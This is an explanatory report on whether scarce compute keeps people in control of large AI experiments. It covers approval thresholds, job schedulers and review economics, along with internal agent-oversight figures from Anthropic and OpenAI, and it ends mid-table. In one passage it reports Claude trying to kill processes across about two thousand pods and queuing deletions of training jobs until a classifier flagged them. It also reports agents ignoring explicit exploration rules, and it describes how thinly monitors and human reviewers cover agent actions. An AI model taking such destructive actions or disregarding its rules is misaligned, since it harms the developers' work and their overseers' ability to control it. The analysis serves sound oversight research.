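# Whether compute scarcity keeps large AI experiments under human control

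## What is the argument that scarce compute keeps people in control of large AI experiments?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models largely by experiment. Someone has an idea for improving training, writes code to test it, runs the code on specialized chips and studies the result. AI systems at these companies now write code for experiments and launch some of the runs themselves, so who decides which experiments go ahead has become a practical question. According to one argument, people will keep deciding about the large experiments even if they stop deciding about the small ones, because chips are scarce and a developer will not commit thousands of them for weeks to an experiment nobody has examined.

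Suppose an AI system working for such a developer submits two requests. One is for a single run on 5,000 chips for four weeks, and the other is for 500 runs that each use one chip for one hour. Developers often measure compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The single run needs 3.36 million GPU-hours, and the 500 small runs need 500 in total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending and hardware, gives about $2 an hour as the usual price for renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At that price, the single run costs about $6.7 million and the 500 small runs cost $1,000 in total.

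A sensible developer would hold the single run until someone had read the proposal. A bug in the code or a badly chosen question would waste four weeks on 5,000 chips that other teams wanted, while a few days of a senior researcher's time would cost very little by comparison. Checking the small runs, however, would take a person more than 80 hours at ten minutes each, and that person's pay would be several times the cost of the chip time. So the developer lets the small runs go ahead and checks the results afterwards, if at all.

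### Training runs, experiments and research agents

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. A computer feeds data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, changes the numbers slightly to improve the output, and repeats. OpenAI says the resulting system comes from "repeating a straightforward optimization step many times" with an enormous amount of compute, and calls the study of such systems largely an experimental science. Researchers can reason about which change to the method ought to help, but they generally have to run the experiment to find out whether it does.

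An experiment is a run done to learn something. Often it is a training run on a smaller model, which researchers repeat with and without the change they want to study. The final training run produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The 5,000-chip run in the example would use between 1 and 4 percent of that compute. At roughly this size, people begin to call an experiment "near-frontier", meaning that its size is a substantial fraction of the developer's largest training run.

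Four kinds of work compete for a developer's chips: experiments, final training runs, serving customers, and running the AI systems that help with the research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs also accounted for a minority of this spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split in actual computation may be less lopsided than the split in spending. Even so, whoever controls experiment compute (the compute used to test ideas) controls a large part of what a developer does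 with its chips.

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks such as writing experiment code, launching jobs and analyzing results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, says AI now does over a weekend experiments that once took him a week of coding. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed without human help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35 percent of the time when launching them. Running agents also takes compute. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and a developer could have used some of the underlying compute for experiments instead.

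Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Launching a job is mostly engineering. Deciding that the job should get 5,000 chips requires a different power, called allocation control here, which is the power to decide which experiments get compute and how much. An agent can launch every job and still have no allocation control if a person has approved each one beforehand.

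### The argument in five steps

The claim that scarcity protects human control rests on a chain of five steps.

1. Compute limits automated research more than labor does.
2. So each large run displaces other valuable work.
3. So the developer reviews large runs before they start and waves through small ones.
4. The reviewers are people.
5. So people keep control of what matters most.

The first step in the argument is that once research agents become good and plentiful, cognitive labor (the thinking work of research, whether done by people or AI systems) becomes abundant, while the number of chips stays roughly the same. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptic's case, which it then opposes, that machine learning is empirical: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Beyond a certain point, adding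 programmers to write experiments doesn't help, because the experiments wait in a queue for chips. This is called a compute bottleneck, where more cognitive labor adds little progress because compute is fixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the series, lists compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Researchers openly disagree about how tight the bottleneck would be, and Tom's Hardware names Forethought and Epoch AI as the two sides.

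In the argument's second step, compute is scarce if every GPU-hour has a rival use, so that giving it to one experiment takes it from another. Even a very large compute budget can be scarce in this sense. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, the company restricted where researchers could run Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training jobs that OpenAI analyzed, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This suggests that compute is scarce at OpenAI, since researchers had plenty of other things to run. The figures do not show how valuable those other things were, though, and a large run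 displaces little of value if the next-best experiment is worth almost nothing.

The third step is that, when a large job would displace valuable work, a prudent developer has someone review it before it runs. The developer sets an approval threshold, the job size above which this review is required, high enough that reviewers don't spend their days on trivial jobs. This step assumes that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones often enough to justify the delay.

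The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Those steps give a developer reason to have large runs reviewed carefully, but they don't establish whether a person or an AI system should do the reviewing. Suppose an AI system could predict the outcome of a 5,000-chip experiment better than any senior researcher. Then the $6.7 million that justified a careful review would equally justify having the AI system do it. Scarce compute makes bad decisions more expensive, which increases the benefit of using the best available judge.

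The argument needs a further premise to show that the reviewers will be people. One possibility is that people have better research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing and which results to trust. There is support for this at present. Anthropic says that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind when it has to choose goals. OpenAI's researchers also believe that they are better than the agents at picking promising directions, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), although one of them doubted that the advantage would last. The premise would fail if AI systems caught up. The other possibility is that the developer requires human approval for reasons of safety or accountability, whoever has the better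 taste. That could be a very good policy, but it does not depend on the chip shortage, since a developer could adopt or drop it either way.

Step 5 also has a gap, because it assumes that what matters happens in large runs. If "what matters" means spending, this is nearly true by definition. If it means the discoveries that make AI systems more capable or more dangerous, the answer depends on how research works. Some new training methods help large models but not small ones, so no number of one-hour runs will reveal them, while others show their benefits in small runs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, reports uncertainty about how far many small experiments could replace a large one. The better a developer can predict large-scale results from small runs, known as proxy experiments, the less it learns about its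 own research by reading only the proposals for large runs.

### Three strengths of human control

"Control" can mean several things here, and the five steps support some of them better than others.

Per-job approval is a rule that a person must approve a given job before it runs. In the example, someone reads the proposal for the 5,000-chip run and says yes or no. This gives people firm control over that run, but it may give them less influence over the research than it seems to. If agents write all the proposals, the reviewer sees only the ideas they chose to propose, and not the hundred others they may have discarded.

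A compute budget is an amount of compute that a team or agent may use without asking for approval of each job. For example, a developer might allow an agent 10,000 GPU-hours a month and let it divide them as it likes. People then control the total, and the agent decides how to use it. In a test by a team centered at Princeton, agents stayed within their budget, but the budget didn't shape their research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team gave the agents thousands of dollars in credits and compute, and six days, to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. Both runs ended with less than half of the credits for using AI models spent. The agents gave up their most ambitious research targets within the first day and ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring.

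People can also choose research directions and leave both the jobs and the spending to agents. Pachocki seems to have something like this in mind when he imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" and adds, in The Decoder's report, that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals." A person who sets a goal such as cheaper training may never see an individual experiment. They would have little control over any given run, but could still have strong control over where the company ends up in two years if the agents pursue the goal as the person meant it.

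A developer can have any of these kinds of control without the others, which makes general assurances hard to interpret. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the finding that human researchers remain in control of the process. By itself, that could mean that people approve every large job or that a few people set goals once a quarter. If the scarcity argument works, it shows that people will approve each job above the threshold. Below the threshold, it supports at most a limit on total compute, and it has little bearing on who chooses the research directions.

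### The rival view

People who expect AI to speed up its own development draw nearly the opposite conclusion from scarce chips. They argue that if large experiments need scarce compute and cognitive labor is abundant, agents will use that labor to learn more from small experiments. Forethought lists some of the ways: extrapolating from small runs, designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early, and improving the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concede that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, but point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs. They therefore think software-driven acceleration, faster progress from better algorithms without more chips, is plausible. *Slow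 corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports them with a thought experiment. It argues that anyone who thinks a company with far fewer researchers and far less time would make much less progress on the same total compute should expect a huge number of very fast researchers to make much more. In a small real case, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had spent months tuning by hand his setup for training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and an agent he left working on it overnight found improvements he had missed. *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, in The Decoder, reports his advice to "remove yourself as the bottleneck" wherever an objective measure of success exists. If most research can be done this way, progress will shift to work that nobody checks, and the developer in the example will read the 5,000-chip proposal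 carefully while the important result comes from one of the 500 runs it approved without a close look.

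## Who decides today how AI developers use their compute?

Large AI developers allocate their chips in stages. Company leaders divide the chips between research and products. Research leaders rank the projects and give each team a budget, and the team chooses its experiments within that budget. A job scheduler, the software that runs a shared cluster of chips, then determines which jobs start and which wait. People make the decisions before this last stage, each of which covers a very large amount of compute, but most jobs start without anyone approving them individually.

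### From company leaders to team budgets

AI developers first divide their compute between research and customers. Around the turn of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard for the company to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. A chip generating images for a user can't test a training method at the same time, so someone at the top of the company has to decide how many chips each side gets.

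According to *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, Machine Heart's summary of a 2026 interview, Brockman described a harsh ranking of priorities under a hard compute budget. Only two items were at the top of the list, a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems for users, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute to support both. The company also moved compute from Sora, its video generator, to another branch of its model development. By choosing among whole products and lines of research in this way, leaders affect what many later computing jobs will be about without looking at the individual jobs.

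It is harder for outsiders to see how developers divide the compute they set aside for research. Denain and Wu estimate, from outside the company, that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their compute and an independent auditor to verify the disclosure. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, includes a hypothetical example of such a disclosure: 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 4 percent to other research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, while 7 percent sits idle.

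A dispute at OpenAI shows in some detail how team budgets worked below the level of the research leaders. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, 20 percent of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023. Fortune (2024), relying on unnamed sources, reported that the team never got close to that. OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and researchers who started a new project between meetings could ask for compute beyond their budget, called "flex" compute. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests, and Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. One source said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

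That account is more than two years old, and OpenAI may do things differently now. Teams there still seem to have their own compute, since researchers surveyed in OpenAI's November 2026 report were asked how much of it they would trade to keep their agents.

Under a system like this, a team needs a superior's agreement when it wants more than its budget. Suppose a team has 2,000 chips for a 13-week quarter, or about 4.4 million GPU-hours. The 5,000-chip run, at 3.36 million GPU-hours, fits within that total, but the team must ask someone above it for the run because it takes more chips at once than the team has. The team can start the 500 one-hour runs without asking, since they would use about a hundredth of one percent of the budget. So a budget already works as a kind of approval threshold, even if an unwritten one. But it guarantees less than the scarcity argument requires, because the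 manager who grants the extra chips may care mostly about which other team loses them and may never ask whether the experiment is a good one.

Leaders can also change the rules for a whole class of models, as OpenAI's leaders did when they restricted Astra in August 2026. OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports that researchers then found other uses for the freed chips. The researchers themselves seem to have chosen most of these replacement experiments.

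### What a job scheduler does

Developers configure their schedulers differently, but the main steps are standard on shared clusters. A researcher or an agent submits a job, which is a script with a request that specifies how many chips it needs, for how long, on whose account and at what priority. The scheduler compares the request with the account's quota, the most compute the account may use at once or over some period. A job within the quota joins the queue. A job that would put the account over its quota has to wait until the team's other jobs finish, and a job larger than the whole quota can't run until somebody raises the limit. The 5,000-chip run would stop at this step if the team's quota were only 2,000 chips.

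The scheduler then ranks the jobs in the queue. Typically it adds up several numbers, such as how long the job has waited, how important the project is and how much the team has used recently, each with a weight that an administrator chose. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, offers a simple formula for recent use:

F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the share of the cluster the team is entitled to, and U is the share it has used recently. A higher F moves the team's jobs up the queue. A team entitled to 20 percent gets F = 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used 20 percent, and 0.25 if it has used 40 percent. An agent that submits thousands of jobs on its team's account therefore pushes the team's next job down the queue without anyone having to step in.

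Next, the scheduler has to find chips for the job. A large training run usually needs all of its chips at once because they constantly exchange results, so it would be no use starting the 5,000-chip run on the first 3,000 chips to come free. As other jobs finish, the scheduler holds their chips until it has enough. To keep the held chips from sitting idle, it uses them for short jobs that will end before the large one is due to start, a practice engineers call backfilling. One-hour jobs on single chips are ideal for this, and on a busy cluster they may start within minutes while a large run waits for days.

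The last step is preemption, where the scheduler stops a running job to free its chips for a more important one. The stopped job goes back into the queue and later resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Preempting a small job wastes almost no compute. But if the 5,000-chip run saves a checkpoint every hour, an interruption can waste up to 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices, plus the time it takes to restart. A run of that size generally needs a high priority or a reserved block of chips, and somebody with authority has to grant either one.

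None of these steps requires information about what the experiment is for. Jobs with the same size, account and priority get the same treatment, whether the experiment is brilliant or pointless. It also makes no difference whether an agent or a researcher submitted the job, unless the developer gives agents separate accounts with their own limits. People control the outcome in the sense that they chose the quotas and weights, but they made those choices before any of the jobs existed.

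Most jobs on such a cluster therefore run without individual human approval. This is an inference from how budgets and schedulers work, because developers have published counts of tasks and agent actions but not of approved jobs. The number of agents each researcher runs also supports it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10 percent were running at least 16. A researcher with 16 agents could approve their largest jobs, but would get little else done if every agent had to ask before each small job.

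### What Anthropic measured in September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

The oversight figures show that people could check only a small part of the agents' work in advance. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead, usually within seconds. It analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business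 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel.

People also see the agents' work in other ways, for example when a researcher reads the results of an experiment they requested. And a decision in Anthropic's count is much smaller than a job, since preparing one experiment can take many edits and commands. Still, no staff could approve a billion decisions beforehand. The monitor doesn't replace a compute reviewer either, because Anthropic built it to catch immediate threats and harmful behavior that develops gradually across several agents. It presumably wouldn't stop a well-behaved agent from wasting a thousand GPU-hours on an unimportant question.

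Most press coverage focused on another number, the 26 percent of AI research and development work that Claude "leads", up from less than 1 percent in February. The word comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it identifies a problem, determines what work is needed, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines AL4, "leads", as the level where AI can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, with a person supervising. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3.

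Anthropic derived these percentages from Slack messages and other internal documents. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for doing this, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

Claude can "lead" a piece of work, as AL4 defines it, whether or not a person approves the compute for it. Suppose a researcher types "find out whether this data mixture still helps at 5,000 chips", and Claude writes the code, launches the run after a manager has approved the chips, and analyzes the result. That fits the definition of AL4. It would still fit if Claude had taken the chips from a standing budget and the manager had never heard of the run. We can therefore learn a good deal from the 26 percent about who does the work, but very little about who controls allocation. The absence of any work at AL5 is somewhat more informative, since it means that a person had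 some part in all the work Anthropic measured, though that part could be as small as typing the prompt.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects AI to make research far more efficient while people keep control of its direction, so that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic also says that human code review has already become its bottleneck. If each employee oversaw a hundred agents' worth of work, people could still choose the directions and divide the budgets, but they could hardly approve jobs one at a time.

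In a sample week from July 13 to July 20, 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that compute that served safety and capability equally counted as capability work, so both numbers are conservative. Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

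If AI-driven work is part of the larger total, the two percentages put a rough limit on its share of compute. Safety work within the AI-driven part can't exceed safety work overall, so 12 percent of that part is at most 6 percent of the total, which means the part is at most half of the total. Work that wasn't AI-driven would therefore have used at least half of the research compute that week, or slightly less depending on rounding. A single week is a small sample, and one large run starting or ending could shift the shares. The percentages also don't show who chose the split. Agents probably did proportionally more safety work because people gave them more of it, but the same 12 percent could result from agents choosing their own projects.

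Anthropic produced all of these numbers itself. It plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor metrics like these with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The technology writer Ramez Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has so far released less detailed data than OpenAI. He also uses data from Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The Google data concerns what agents can do there and doesn't show who allocates the chips at Google DeepMind.

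### What OpenAI's agents do and what its people keep

OpenAI's figures also come from the company itself, in reports from September and November 2026. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI says that people still choose the priorities, judge the ideas and results, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, on the use of agents in business, repeats the claim that people choose the priorities and judge the results.

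In OpenAI's statement, "scale" is the important word for compute, because scaling up an idea means giving it a larger run. But the statement is very general. It would be true whether a committee debated every run above 100 chips or a busy manager agreed to whatever an agent recommended.

OpenAI does have some data to support it. The company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's taxonomy of six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The decide phase includes choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and tokens are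 a poor measure of influence. The code for an experiment may take many thousands of tokens, while "give this one 5,000 chips" takes about ten. Agents could therefore come to have a large influence on allocation even if planning remained a tiny share of their output.

Of the tasks below, agents working without human help succeeded most often at monitoring training runs and much less often at starting them, according to the November report.

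| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives averages for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

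One likely reason agents are better at monitoring runs than launching them is that monitoring mostly involves reading charts and logs and noticing when something looks wrong. To launch a run, an agent has to get the code, data, settings and chips to work together, and a mistake in any of them can spoil it. The 35 percent figure measures how well agents can launch runs, not whether developers allow them to. An agent that fails at two launches out of three may still have the credentials to keep trying, and a developer could require human approval even for an agent that never failed. Still, as long as most unaided launches fail, a developer would be foolish to let an agent launch a run on thousands of chips unsupervised.

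The September report explains how OpenAI estimated these rates for tasks from January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify records of past work by whether the agents doing the work had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. "Researcher" covered anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

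This is a reasonable way to measure a large amount of messy work, but it may well overstate the agents' performance, since tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier to get right. Because the method needs a known outcome, it will also tend to leave out the decisions that matter here, such as whether to give an idea another thousand chips. Whether such a decision was right may not be clear for months, if ever.

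The improvement over time is also hard to interpret. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The rates would rise even with the same model if researchers had learned which tasks suit agents, but would understate the models' improvement if researchers had started delegating harder tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

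OpenAI also asked who came up with the key ideas behind its recent models. This matters for control because a person who approves an agent's proposal has less influence over the research than one who thought of the experiment. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) credited people with every idea they identified as central, though models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, researchers in post-training (which shapes a pretrained model's behavior) and in safety monitoring credited people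 with all the ideas they named.

These are researchers' recollections of their own work, and people are not very good at remembering where an idea came from in a long conversation. Still, two of them volunteered a contribution from Codex that they could easily have left out. The change is small, but it appeared between one model and the next, and in pretraining, where testing an idea at full scale can take a large number of chips.

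OpenAI's researchers value the agents as helpers. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. But some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which someone has to review closely before scaling it up. TechRadar reports that agents struggle to plan experiments and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. So OpenAI's researchers now have a practical reason to check an agent's experiment carefully before giving it more chips, whether or not company policy requires it.

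## Why review large runs and let small ones through?

Reviewing a job takes up someone's time and delays the result. A developer that simply wants to use its chips well should therefore review a job only when it expects the review to prevent enough waste to justify the time and delay. Review becomes worthwhile at some size between a one-hour run on a single chip and the 5,000-chip run.

### The review rule

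Suppose a job needs c dollars of compute. Let q be the chance that the job is wasteful, because of a bug or because nobody needs the answer, and let r be the share of wasteful jobs that a reviewer catches. Review then saves q·r·c dollars per job on average. If a fifth of jobs are wasteful and the reviewer catches half of those, review saves an average of a tenth of the spending.

When compute is scarce, a GPU-hour can be worth more to a developer than its price. λ (lambda) is the value of compute divided by its price. If a GPU-hour costs $2 but would produce $6 of value in the best waiting experiment, λ is 3. The average saving is then q·r·λ·c.

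Against this saving stand w, the cost of the reviewer's time, and d, the cost of the delay. Review pays when

q·r·λ·c > w + d

and dividing both sides by q·r·λ gives the approval threshold:

c* = (w + d)/(q·r·λ)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review uses $100 of the reviewer's time and causes $50 worth of delay, and that q is 0.2, r is 0.5 and λ is 1. The threshold is then $150/0.1 = $1,500, or 750 GPU-hours at $2 each. A two-day run on 16 chips would be just above it. If compute is worth three times its price, the threshold falls to $500, or 250 GPU-hours.

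The two requests from the opening example are far from these thresholds. Reviewing a one-hour run on one chip would cost $150 and save 20 cents on average. Reviewing the $6.7 million run would save about $670,000 on average, enough to pay for a committee. A developer could be badly wrong about q and r and still treat both requests correctly. The estimates matter mostly for jobs that cost between a few hundred dollars and a few tens of thousands.

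The threshold moves a lot as AI systems take over more of the work:

| Case | Change from the first example | Threshold | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | none | $1,500 | 750 |
| Scarcer compute | λ = 3 | $500 | 250 |
| Fast agents waiting for an answer | d = $500 | $6,000 | 3,000 |
| Fast agents and scarcer compute | d = $500, λ = 3 | $2,000 | 1,000 |
| Automated reviewer | w = $1, d = $1 | $20 | 10 |

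A researcher who submits a job in the evening loses very little by waiting until morning for an answer, but an agent could have run and analyzed five more experiments overnight. For agents, then, d is higher, and the developer should let larger jobs through without human review. The developer can reduce the loss by giving the agent other work while it waits.

An automated reviewer has the opposite effect. If an AI system can read a proposal in seconds for about a dollar, and catches waste as often as a person does, it makes sense to review nearly everything. So with faster agents and cheaper automated review, people could read fewer proposals while a larger share of jobs gets some kind of review. This doesn't settle whether people should still review the large jobs.

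The rule treats the delay as a fixed cost, but if the developer keeps chips idle during the review, the cost grows with the size of the job. Keeping 5,000 chips idle for a day wastes $240,000 of compute. With q·r at 0.1, a review of a run of any size is worth the delay only if it finishes within a tenth of the run's length, or 2.8 days for the four-week run. A developer should therefore finish the review before it reserves the chips.

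A reviewer can also stop a good experiment by mistake. Suppose good experiments are worth twice the compute they use, so stopping one loses a net amount equal to its compute. In the example, four fifths of jobs are good, so if the reviewer wrongly stops one in eight of them, the loss is a tenth of all spending, which exactly cancels the saving. Review is then worthless for a job of any size, and the developer still pays for the reviewer's time. Wrong rejections and wrong approvals both lose more when a run is large, so size is a reason to review a run only if the reviewer has good enough research taste.

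### Cheap jobs can do expensive damage

This rule is based only on how much compute a run could waste. A $2 job runs without review even if it could delete another team's work or copy a model's weights to an outside server.

In a similar incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) during one long session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Deleting a job takes almost no compute, so no approval threshold in GPU-hours would have caught these commands.

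A developer can add expected harm to the left side of the rule. If a job has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $1,000. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful jobs saves an average of $500 per review, which justifies a $150 review even if the job uses no compute. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and selecting jobs by what they can do is easier. Anthropic's classifier works roughly this way. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, whatever they cost to run.

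### How job sizes vary on real clusters

A size threshold is most useful when a few jobs use most of the compute, because reviewers can then cover most of it by reviewing only those jobs. Several organizations have published job records that show how concentrated their compute use was, though most of the records come from before agents launched many experiments.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyzes six months of jobs from 2023 on Kalos and Seren, two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters with about 4,700 chips between them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzes 4 million jobs over 11 months on RSC-1 and RSC-2, two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 chips. The newest detailed figures come from *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), which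 describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 chips that a single project used to develop medical language models. Each server in the table holds eight chips.

| Cluster | Period | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | March–August 2023 | Evaluation: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Pretraining: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time |
| RSC-1 and RSC-2 | 2023–2024 | Under one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | 256 or more chips: over 66% (RSC-1) and 52% (RSC-2) of GPU time |
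| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | One server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | 17 or more servers: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |

On Seren, pretraining made up 0.9 percent of jobs but used 69.5 percent of GPU time. The median job on both Shanghai clusters lasted two minutes.

These figures fit the rule well. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, so its pretraining jobs came to about 640, or three to four a day. One person could have read a proposal for each and covered 94 percent of the cluster's GPU time. The workload would have been even lighter, because a training run that crashes and restarts appears in the records as several jobs.

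Reviewing every job would have been impractical. Meta's two clusters received about 11,600 jobs a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take around 240 people working full time. The average job used about 38 GPU-hours, or about $75 at $2 per GPU-hour, far below the $1,500 threshold in the example. *BootSeer* (2025) reports a similarly high volume at another large organization, with more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster.

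Small jobs are still very common. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined 500,000 job records from a shared cluster and found that requests for a single H100 made up 43 percent of demand, while requests for a single A100, an older chip, made up another 38 percent.

Reviewers could probably cover a smaller share of spending at a frontier developer than at Kalos, where most of the GPU time went to pretraining the laboratory's own models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs were a much smaller part of OpenAI's research spending. Meta's research clusters may be more like a frontier developer's. Jobs on 4,000 or more chips used only 12 percent of their compute, so a review threshold at that size would have missed most of the spending. Coverage would also fall if agents moved more work into small jobs.

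The same records suggest watching a run and stopping it if it goes badly, as an alternative to reviewing it before it starts. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users canceled used 73.5 percent of GPU time. In Shanghai, they made up about 7 percent of jobs but used more than 60 percent of GPU time. Much of that time was not wasted. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often can't tell in advance how long a model should train, so they set a generous limit, watch the results and stop the run when the model no longer improves. Hu and colleagues also found researchers pausing runs to change the settings after something looked wrong.

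Monitoring a run reduces how much a review beforehand can save. If someone would notice a wasteful run a tenth of the way through, reviewing it first saves only that tenth of its cost, and the threshold in the first example rises from $1,500 to $15,000. The 5,000-chip run would still be worth reviewing, because the review would save about $67,000 on average. But for many medium-sized jobs, it would be better to start immediately and monitor the charts, which OpenAI's agents already do fairly well.

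Many bugs show up early. Failed jobs made up 16.9 percent of all jobs on SAKURAONE but used 0.3 percent of GPU time. Training charts are much less useful for spotting a badly chosen question. A run can train smoothly for four weeks and produce a precise answer that nobody needed, so a reviewer has to catch that kind of waste by reading the proposal.

### How supercomputer centers review requests

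Scientists have shared scarce computers for decades, and the programs that allocate them put more effort into reviewing larger requests. ACCESS, a US program that gives researchers time on shared computing systems, has four tiers, which ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out:

| Tier | Limit in credits | Applicant submits | Review | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
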